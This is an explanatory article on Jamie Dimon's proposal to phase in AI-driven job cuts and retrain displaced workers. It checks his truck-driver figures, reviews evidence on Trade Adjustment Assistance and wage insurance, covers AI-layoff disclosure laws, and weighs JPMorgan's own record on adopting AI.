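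## What would the slowdown and retraining that Dimon asked for involve?

Dimon explained his proposal mainly with the example of self-driving trucks replacing two million drivers at once. He had the number of drivers about right but greatly overstated their pay. The programme he named as a precedent, Trade Adjustment Assistance, has accepted no new cases since 2022. US law requires employers to give notice of large layoffs, but not to spread the cuts over years or retrain anyone.

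### The two million truck drivers

At Davos, Dimon imagined drivers going from $150,000 a year to a job that might pay $25,000, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. A month later, he told investors that drivers made $120,000 on average and that the $25,000 job would be "stocking shelves", according to JPMorgan Chase's transcript.

Neither salary is close to the official one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) put the number of heavy-truck drivers at 2,062,040 in May 2025 and their median pay at $28.19 an hour, or about $58,640 for a full-time year of 2,080 hours. The survey leaves out overtime and the self-employed, so some drivers make more than it suggests. But only one in ten earned over $78,800 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*. Dimon may have meant the income of drivers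 who own their trucks, before fuel and repairs, but he didn't say so.

Dimon's figure of $25,000 for the next job is too low, at least for full-time work. The median worker who stocks shelves or fills orders earns $17.95 an hour, or about $37,340 for a full-time year. At that rate, someone earning $25,000 a year works about 27 hours a week.

| Assumption | Pay as a driver | Pay in the next job | Yearly loss per driver | Yearly loss for 2 million drivers |
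|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimon, January | $150,000 | $25,000 | $125,000 | $250 billion |
| Dimon, February | $120,000 | $25,000 | $95,000 | $190 billion |
| Official median for drivers, Dimon's next job | $58,640 | $25,000 | $33,640 | $67 billion |
| Official medians for both jobs | $58,640 | $37,340 | $21,300 | $43 billion |

With official figures for both jobs, the loss is less than a quarter of what Dimon's February numbers imply, but a typical driver would still lose more than a third of their pay. The table also assumes that every driver finds the next job immediately. The United States has about 2.8 million stockers and order fillers, so two million drivers could not all join them at once, and many would earn nothing for a while.

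### What five years would change

If trucking companies cut the jobs at an even pace over the five years Dimon suggested in February, 400,000 would go each year.

The third row of the table uses official pay for drivers and Dimon's $25,000 for the next job. If all the drivers lost their jobs on the first day, they would lose $336 billion of earnings over the five years. Phasing in the job losses would halve that to $168 billion, because the average driver would keep the old job for half the period. But after the fifth year, the loss would be $67 billion a year either way, unless the drivers had used the time to retire or find something better than a $25,000 job.

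Some drivers would leave trucking anyway. The Bureau projects 237,600 openings for drivers a year, nearly all of them to replace people who retire or change occupation, so about one driver in ten leaves each year. If that rate held while the workforce shrank, around 500,000 of the two million would leave voluntarily over five years. The other 1.5 million would still lose their jobs, so attrition can't absorb the end of a whole occupation the way it can absorb a 20% cut in a bank's operations staff over the same period.

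The slowdown would also cost trucking companies about $293 billion over the five years in wages for drivers they no longer needed, and road users would wait longer for the safer trucks that Dimon expects. A company that kept its drivers while a rival automated would lose business, so a purely voluntary slowdown probably wouldn't last. The government would have to require every company to follow the same timetable or pay them enough to do so.

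### Trade Adjustment Assistance

TAA already offered most of what Dimon wanted to happen during those five years, such as retraining, relocation and income support. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) traces the programme to the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, when President John F. Kennedy wanted to lower tariffs and argued that the workers hurt by imports should not bear the full cost. Some thirty years later, under Bill Clinton, Congress extended it to people whose plants had moved to Mexico or Canada. Dimon told investors he thought the programme began under Clinton.

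In the programme's first six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications, because the law set a strict test and the commission in charge interpreted it even more strictly. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then took a harder line, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years. Service workers became eligible only in 2009.

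To get help, workers or someone acting for them filed a petition with the Department of Labor. Officials investigated whether foreign competition had contributed significantly to the job losses, and if so certified the whole group. The state then got the workers' names from the employer, contacted them and checked whether each one qualified.

D'Amico and Schochet (2012), in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, describe what a worker could then receive under the rules of the time:

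- tuition for training that could last more than two years
- weekly payments equal to unemployment benefit, normally for up to a year including the ordinary benefit, and for another 65 weeks during full-time training
- allowances for job searches and moving house, and a tax credit for health insurance
- for workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job, half the difference in pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000

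The last of these is called wage insurance. If it had covered an older truck driver whose pay fell from $58,640 to $25,000 a year, it would have paid half the difference, at a rate of $16,820 a year, and the driver would have used up the $10,000 in about seven months.

A 2015 law set an end date for the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022), and Congress did not extend the programme. Since 1 July 2022 the Department of Labor has not accepted new petitions or decided old ones, though workers who had already qualified could keep their benefits. By 9 December 2024, 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were pending, according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024). Reviving the programme unchanged would not help Dimon's truck drivers, because they would have lost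 their jobs to software rather than imports.

### Did it work?

At Davos, Dimon said that TAA "did not work" and had been "incredibly poorly done".

The best-known evaluation supports him. The research firms Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates carried it out for the Department of Labor and published the results in 2012. They could not assign workers to the programme at random, because everyone eligible had a right to it. Instead, they matched participants from petitions certified in 2005 and 2006 with unemployed people who were not eligible but were similar in age, education, past earnings and many other characteristics. They then followed both groups for four years.

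Participants did much worse for the first two years, largely because they were in training while the others were looking for work. By the fourth year they had nearly caught up, earning either about the same as the others or $3,300 less, depending on the comparison group. Of those who had trained for an occupation and were working in the fourth year, only 37% worked in that occupation. Over the whole period, participants had less total income than the others, even counting their benefits. Leibenluft reports that the researchers estimated the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant, without accounting for any help the programme gave in getting free-trade policies passed.

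D'Amico and Schochet gave reasons to doubt that this result was conclusive. Four years may be too short to judge training that can last more than two. About half the trainees finished after the recession of the late 2000s had begun, while many in the comparison group had found work before it. About half of the participants drew income support without taking the training the programme paid for, and their results were especially poor. Some were close to retirement and did not expect to work again.

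The economist Benjamin Hyman used a cleverer comparison in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* Some of the government investigators who decided petitions were much more lenient than others, and groups of workers were assigned to them largely by chance. Hyman therefore compared workers who were approved because they got a lenient investigator with similar workers who got a strict one and were denied. This addresses a weakness of the 2012 study, whose matched groups might have differed in ways the data did not record, such as motivation.

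Using census data on 300,000 workers, Hyman found that workers whose petitions were approved earned a total of $50,000 more over ten years. They gave up roughly $10,000 of income during training, according to Leibenluft. The yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year, though Leibenluft notes that this happened only in states where training was short. Hyman's method mainly measures the effect for workers with borderline petitions, where the choice of investigator could change the result. Workers with an obvious case might have gained more or less.

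Hyman also studied wage insurance, with Brian Kovak and Adam Leive. They compared workers just over the minimum age of 50 with those just under it. To check that nothing else changed at 50, they made the same comparison among workers whose petitions had failed. According to NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, and earned $18,000 (26%) more over four years. The gain came mostly from returning to work sooner, and the effect on employment had disappeared by the fourth year. The researchers estimate that the scheme more than paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue.

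*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of workers in Virginia, suggested that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects. Wage insurance is also simpler to run, because nobody has to predict which occupations will need people in two years.

So Dimon is right that TAA was poorly done, but "it did not work" is too strong. The more recent studies, which have stronger designs, found that it helped many of the workers who got in. Its clearest failure was that most of the people it was meant for never got in. Leibenluft cites an estimate that Chinese imports eliminated as many as two million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006 the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Dimon's example would bring 400,000 truck drivers a year into such a programme.

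Some evidence also supports Dimon's worry about unrest, though it concerns votes rather than riots. Leibenluft describes a study of the 2004 election in which the political scientist Yotam Margalit found that job losses caused by foreign competition turned voters against the governing party more than other job losses did. This effect was larger where officials had refused more of the applicants.

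Leibenluft concludes from TAA that most help for workers who lose their jobs to AI should be open to all displaced workers, whatever the cause. TAA put a lot of effort into screening out people whose job losses had nothing to do with trade, and this delayed or denied help to many who had lost jobs because of trade. Proving that AI caused a layoff would probably be even harder, since imports at least show up in trade statistics.

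### What an employer must do now

An American employer that wants to replace workers with AI needs no one's permission. Its main duty is to give notice under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. Despite its name, the act does not require retraining.

The federal WARN Act applies to employers with at least 100 employees that lay off 50 or more at one site, according to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*. Those workers must also make up at least a third of the site's staff, unless the employer is closing the site or a unit there, or laying off at least 500 people. The employer must warn the workers 60 days ahead, but it does not have to say whether AI was the reason. It also does not have to give notice when it shrinks a team by leaving vacancies unfilled.

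New York's version of the WARN Act is stricter. It covers employers with 50 or more full-time staff, and layoffs of 25 people if they make up a third of a site's staff. Employers must usually give 90 days' notice (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). Since March 2025, the state's form has also required employers to say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses and, if so, to name the technology.

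In roughly the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none answered yes, according to the National Law Review. Yet employers across the country have freely cited AI elsewhere. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 54,694 job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2025 and 142,393 in the same months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts this year (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

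Some of those cuts will have happened outside New York or been too small to need a notice. But companies also have different incentives in each case, because telling investors that AI has replaced staff makes them sound efficient, while saying so on a state form invites questions from officials and journalists. Neither count is a good measure of how many jobs have been lost to AI.

Three states now require some disclosure of AI's part in layoffs, according to Giella. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill on 30 September 2026 that requires employers to disclose more when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. The bill does not change the 60-day notice period, the size thresholds or the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

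New York's legislature went further in June, when both houses passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Because the reports would cover hiring, they could show jobs that a company never fills, which layoff notices don't include.

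These measures would give government the better information it would need for any plan like Dimon's. They would delay a layoff by at most the 60-day notice period, which is about a thirtieth of the five years he suggested for the drivers.

### Jensen Huang's reply

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a different view at Davos. He argued that a shortage of workers was the more immediate problem, and pointed to the electricians, plumbers and builders needed for data centres and chip factories. Nvidia sells chips for those data centres, so Huang has an obvious interest in describing AI as a source of jobs.

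He has a point about the next job. Construction and extraction workers earned an average of $65,360 in May 2025 and heavy-truck drivers earned $59,710, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A driver who could move into one of the better-paid trades might lose nothing in the long run. The Bureau expects the number of drivers to grow by 4% between 2024 and 2034, so it is not forecasting anything like Dimon's scenario.

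But the country has only about 757,000 electricians, and learning the trade takes years. Even construction and extraction as a whole, with 6.4 million workers, could not quickly absorb two million more. A shortage of electricians helps out-of-work drivers only if someone pays for their training and their living expenses while they train. On that point, Huang's argument strengthens the case for the retraining that Dimon wants.

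### Slowing job cuts and slowing AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a different kind of slowdown, in the development of the most advanced AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

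Amodei's proposals cover the companies that develop models, whereas Dimon was talking about employers that use them. A trucking company or a bank could still replace staff as fast as it liked under Amodei's rules, using models already on sale. Dimon's rules would make employers take longer to cut jobs, but AI companies could keep building stronger models. Slower development might give workers more time by delaying models that can do more of their work, but 60 to 90 days is far too short for a driver to train as an electrician.

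## Does the bank's practice fit Dimon's call?

JPMorgan has not clearly broken any standard that Dimon set at Davos. He asked for protection against sudden mass layoffs, and the bank was still adding employees in mid-2026. The more serious criticism is that he has done little in public to bring about the policy he says society needs.

### The charge

JPMorgan helps set the pace of AI adoption that worries its chief executive. Six months after Dimon's warning at Davos, the bank's count of AI use cases had roughly doubled, and it was preparing agents that could work for hours. Dimon was also telling analysts that AI had cut jobs by 30 to 40% in some units. He has not offered a slower timetable. If the harm he fears occurs, taxpayers will pay for much of the retraining, and the bank will keep any savings that competition doesn't force it to pass on.

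*Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to move to new jobs over the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast employers automate and how that affects demand for labour. Only about one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining. The declining fields include office and administrative support, which covers much of what a bank's operations staff do. JPMorgan can't change the national total much on its own, but Dimon's warning was about what employers like his will do collectively.

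The press has mostly stopped short of calling Dimon a hypocrite. The Next Web came closest in July, after he argued that AI would benefit customers rather than shareholders. It wrote that "the distinction is academic" for employees in the units that had shrunk by 30 or 40%.

### The defence

The example in Dimon's warning was two million truck drivers losing their jobs at once, and nothing at JPMorgan resembles that. Even the deepest cuts he has described were in parts of the bank, which was still growing overall. He never asked companies to adopt AI slowly. But he has also never said what pace would be too fast, so critics can't measure the bank against a specific figure.

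Dimon can also say that the bank looks after its own employees. Quiroz-Gutierrez took this view in Fortune, writing that JPMorgan was "taking critical steps to prepare" and citing its redeployment plans. The evidence for those plans still comes almost entirely from Dimon's own statements.

His other argument is competition. According to JPMorgan Chase's transcript, he told investors in February that the bank had once assured itself that Stripe, PayPal and "Cash" (presumably Cash App) would not affect it, and that it would not repeat that mistake. He added that its main competitors were back in the United States and Europe, including the Japanese banks. On this view, a bank that held back on AI would lose customers to one that did not, and its workers might lose their jobs anyway.

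In July the bank advised staff to think before using AI, but this doesn't support the defence, because the bank was concerned about cost. The Next Web reported that Jeremy Barnum, the chief financial officer, called spending on tokens trivial for now but expected it to rise in the second half of the year.

### Two banks choose a speed

A small example can test the argument from competition. Two similar banks, A and B, each earn $100 million a year, and each can adopt AI fast or slowly. Adopting fast costs $10 million a year in severance, rushed systems and mistakes. The savings from AI go to customers as lower prices, as Dimon expects. If only one bank adopts fast, its lower prices take $30 million of profit from the other. If both do, neither takes customers from the other.

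| Yearly profit | B adopts slowly | B adopts fast |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts slowly | A $100 million, B $100 million | A $70 million, B $120 million |
| A adopts fast | A $120 million, B $70 million | A $90 million, B $90 million |

A earns $20 million more by going fast, whether B is slow ($120 million rather than $100 million) or fast ($90 million rather than $70 million). The same reasoning applies to B, so both should go fast. The result is what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which they earn $90 million each, although each would have earned $100 million if both had gone slowly.

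A promise between the banks to go slowly would probably fail, since either could gain $20 million by breaking it. Antitrust authorities might also object to the promise. A law could work by fining a bank more than $20 million a year for going fast, because slow adoption would then be more profitable whatever the other bank did. Paying each bank more than $20 million to go slowly would have the same effect. That is closer to the incentives Dimon prefers, but taxpayers would pay for it.

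A bank in this position can race today and sincerely support a rule that would stop the race, because the rule would leave it $10 million better off. JPMorgan's rivals are already using AI. Bank of America has more than 200,000 employees using AI tools, and nearly nine in ten Citigroup employees use that bank's tools, as Almazora reported in August.

### Where the example falls short

The result holds only if a bank that goes fast wins business worth more than the speed costs it. If going fast took only $5 million of profit from the slower bank, both banks would go slowly even without a rule.

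A rule must also cover nearly everyone who competes. Suppose it binds A and B, but a foreign bank or a financial technology company outside the rule adopts AI quickly and takes $15 million of profit from each. Each would then earn $85 million, less than the $90 million it earned by racing. American rules could fairly easily cover a foreign bank's staff in New York, but not the people who process its payments in another country.

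If each fast bank passes on $40 million of savings a year, a rule that slows both banks costs customers $80 million a year for as long as it lasts. The table leaves out the workers, who are the reason for having a rule. Whether the rule is worth having depends on how much they would gain from the extra time, which can't be worked out from the banks' profits.

JPMorgan may also be better at AI than its rivals, which would weaken Dimon's case. If A were better at AI than B, it might take $15 million of profit from B even when both go fast. It would then earn $105 million in the race and only $100 million under the rule, so it would prefer the race. Dimon expects JPMorgan to win in most areas, so he has less reason to want everyone to slow down.

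A bigger gap is that the example treats fast adoption and fast job cuts as one decision, when they are separate. A bank can install a system this year and let the team shrink over several years as people leave. It would pay some people it no longer needed, but JPMorgan could afford to. If AI displaced 3,000 of its employees in a year and the bank kept them for another year at $80,000 each, the bill would be $240 million, or about 0.4% of its 2025 profit. A trucking company could not afford to do the same for its drivers, whose pay is a large part of its costs. So competition explains why JPMorgan adopts AI quickly, but it would be a weak reason for laying people off quickly.

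### Dimon's list and the bank's record

The table compares what Dimon asked government and business to prepare with what he and the bank have disclosed about JPMorgan's own staff.

| Measure | What the bank has done | What it has only said | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase in job cuts | Kept total headcount rising while some units shrank by 30 to 40% | Normal departures could absorb much of the change | How quickly those units shrank, and how many people it laid off |
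| Retrain | Offered voluntary courses, including in AI, and help with tuition | It is "preparing" to make sure it can retrain its people | How many displaced employees have retrained, and for which jobs |
| Relocate | Added jobs in Texas and cut them in New York City, for reasons Dimon links to tax | Nothing specific for staff displaced by AI | Whether it pays for displaced employees to move |
| Income support | No scheme that Dimon has described | "We could do stuff like that" | Severance terms, and whether it protects the pay of people who take a lesser job |
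| Early retirement | No AI-related offer that Dimon has described | It could offer early retirement | Whether anyone displaced by AI has received an offer |
| Accept a government rule on layoffs | Nothing yet, since no such US rule exists | "We would agree," if it were needed "to save society" | Whether it would support or oppose an actual bill |

Retraining is the only measure for which the bank can show an established programme, and that programme is for all staff. Phasing in is harder to judge without knowing how quickly the units shrank.

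The bank's best answer to job losses from AI is redeployment, which is not really on Dimon's list of measures for society. Redeployment works at JPMorgan because a growing bank has other jobs to offer. A trucking company that no longer needs drivers has very few, so even if the bank's record is as good as Dimon says, it is not much of a model for trucking, the example he keeps using.

### People the bank never hires

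Shrinking a team by leaving vacancies unfilled spares its current members but leaves fewer jobs for people outside the bank. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report on this problem by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. The researchers found that the United States has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers never hired these workers, so, as the researchers wrote, "the missing workers aren't being laid off."

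The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, since high interest rates also discourage hiring and many companies overhired during the pandemic. The dates support their caution, because they count the fall from April 2023, more than a year before JPMorgan began rolling out LLM Suite, when few large companies could have been using generative AI for much of their work. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued.

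Their figures on junior jobs are more suggestive. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its average since 2021. It hardly changed across the broader economy. Interest rates affect every industry, so they can't easily explain this difference. Pandemic hiring might, because industries that use a lot of AI, such as technology, did much of it.

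This shows a weakness in Dimon's list, though not that JPMorgan has hired fewer graduates. Most of the list is for people who already have jobs. A limit on layoffs would do nothing for people who can't get hired, and it could make their search harder, because managers who can't easily dismiss people later will be more careful about hiring them.

Dimon could reply that attrition is still the least harmful way to shrink. A 50-year-old payments clerk who loses her job may never earn as much again, while a graduate turned down by one bank can apply to another. That is a good reply if only a few employers are shrinking. If most large employers leave the same kinds of jobs unfilled at once, the graduate has few other places to apply, even though each company has laid off hardly anyone.

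Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy, has proposed a remedy that would reach those graduates. Irwin and Brown report that he wants governments to put full employment ahead of cash payments to people who lose their jobs, and to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in areas such as caregiving, education and public services. The subtitle of the missing-jobs report, given on the Burning Glass Institute's *All Research* page, suggests more hope for the private sector, describing AI as "opening new routes between jobs for those who can reach them". The kind of retraining Dimon wants would help people reach those routes.

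### A rule that no one is about to pass

JPMorgan gives up very little by saying "we would agree" to a limit on layoffs while Washington has no plans for one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Congress had failed to address the disruption AI could cause to the workforce and that the White House had played down the risk of widespread job losses. That week a reporter asked President Trump whether truckers could lose their jobs to AI. "Right now, they're not," he replied, according to the Associated Press report *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

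Dimon would be more convincing if he had backed a particular measure. He named no bill at Davos, and in February he told the analysts to write the policy themselves. The bank may still have lobbied on the subject. Federal law requires organisations that lobby to report the issues and bills involved every quarter, so JPMorgan's filings could show this, though they may miss work done through trade associations. The bank's position on New York's AI and hiring bill would be a good test, since the bank has its headquarters there and the bill would only require employers to report information.

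Some companies have already put money into the policies Dimon describes. Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican and former governor of Indiana, launched RAISE US in June. It will design and test "new corporate incentives to retrain and redeploy workers", according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). In March, Dimon had called for a system of retraining incentives. The group is starting with four states because Raimondo has little hope of bold action by Congress in the next few years, she told Boak. It is also exploring corporate tax changes that would help keep people in work.

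RAISE US had commitments of more than $735 million by late October, according to *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (Allen, 2026). Its lead sponsor is Bank of America, one of JPMorgan's closest rivals, as The Decoder reported. Neither these reports nor Boak's lists JPMorgan among the corporate backers.

That does not prove JPMorgan is indifferent. Bank of America is funding apprenticeships in advanced manufacturing, which will do little for its own back-office staff, and several of the other backers sell the AI that may replace people. JPMorgan also supports training outside the bank. According to JPMorganChase, Dimon is the founding chair of a New York jobs council that brings together chief executives, colleges and community groups. It aims to prepare New Yorkers for work and open up opportunities for them, which is useful but is not a plan for mass displacement. Still,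 Dimon complained in February that business and government were not really discussing the problem. Four months later, a well-funded group of companies and governors had begun discussing it, and his bank was not prominent in that group.

### The August industry effort

Dimon did organise other companies around the risks of AI in 2026, but over security. In July he began calling the heads of large banks and technology companies to invite them to join a coalition. More than 40 companies had signed up by early August, according to Almazora's summary of a Reuters report. They were to share what they knew about how companies use AI, its risks and the safeguards they need, and to coordinate with federal regulators. That description was broad enough to include jobs.

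Dimon built the coalition out of the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a cybersecurity group that JPMorgan had helped to found. When the alliance launched in May, its biggest goal was to change how the country plans for a major cybersecurity crisis, according to Geller (2026), in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*. Dimon expressed a similar worry in July, when he said that releasing Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, was like "giving ballistic missiles to individuals".

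The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026), with Dimon as chair and nearly 50 member companies, listed seven aims in its expansion statement of 29 September. None concerns jobs, retraining or layoffs. The aims include fixing weaknesses that language models expose, making open-source code safer, recovering faster from attacks and promoting the secure adoption of language models. The alliance also plans to work with Congress and the administration, but on policies for the security and resilience of infrastructure.

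Dimon had good reasons to put security first. An attack on the payment system could do enormous damage in a day, and a group of power companies, banks and airlines is an odd place to write labour policy. But he brought more than 40 companies into the alliance in about a month, which shows what he can do when he treats a risk as urgent. FedEx, which depends on drivers, is a member. At least eight other members, including Amazon, Apple, AT&T and Bank of America, also back RAISE US, so joining one effort did not stop them from joining the other.
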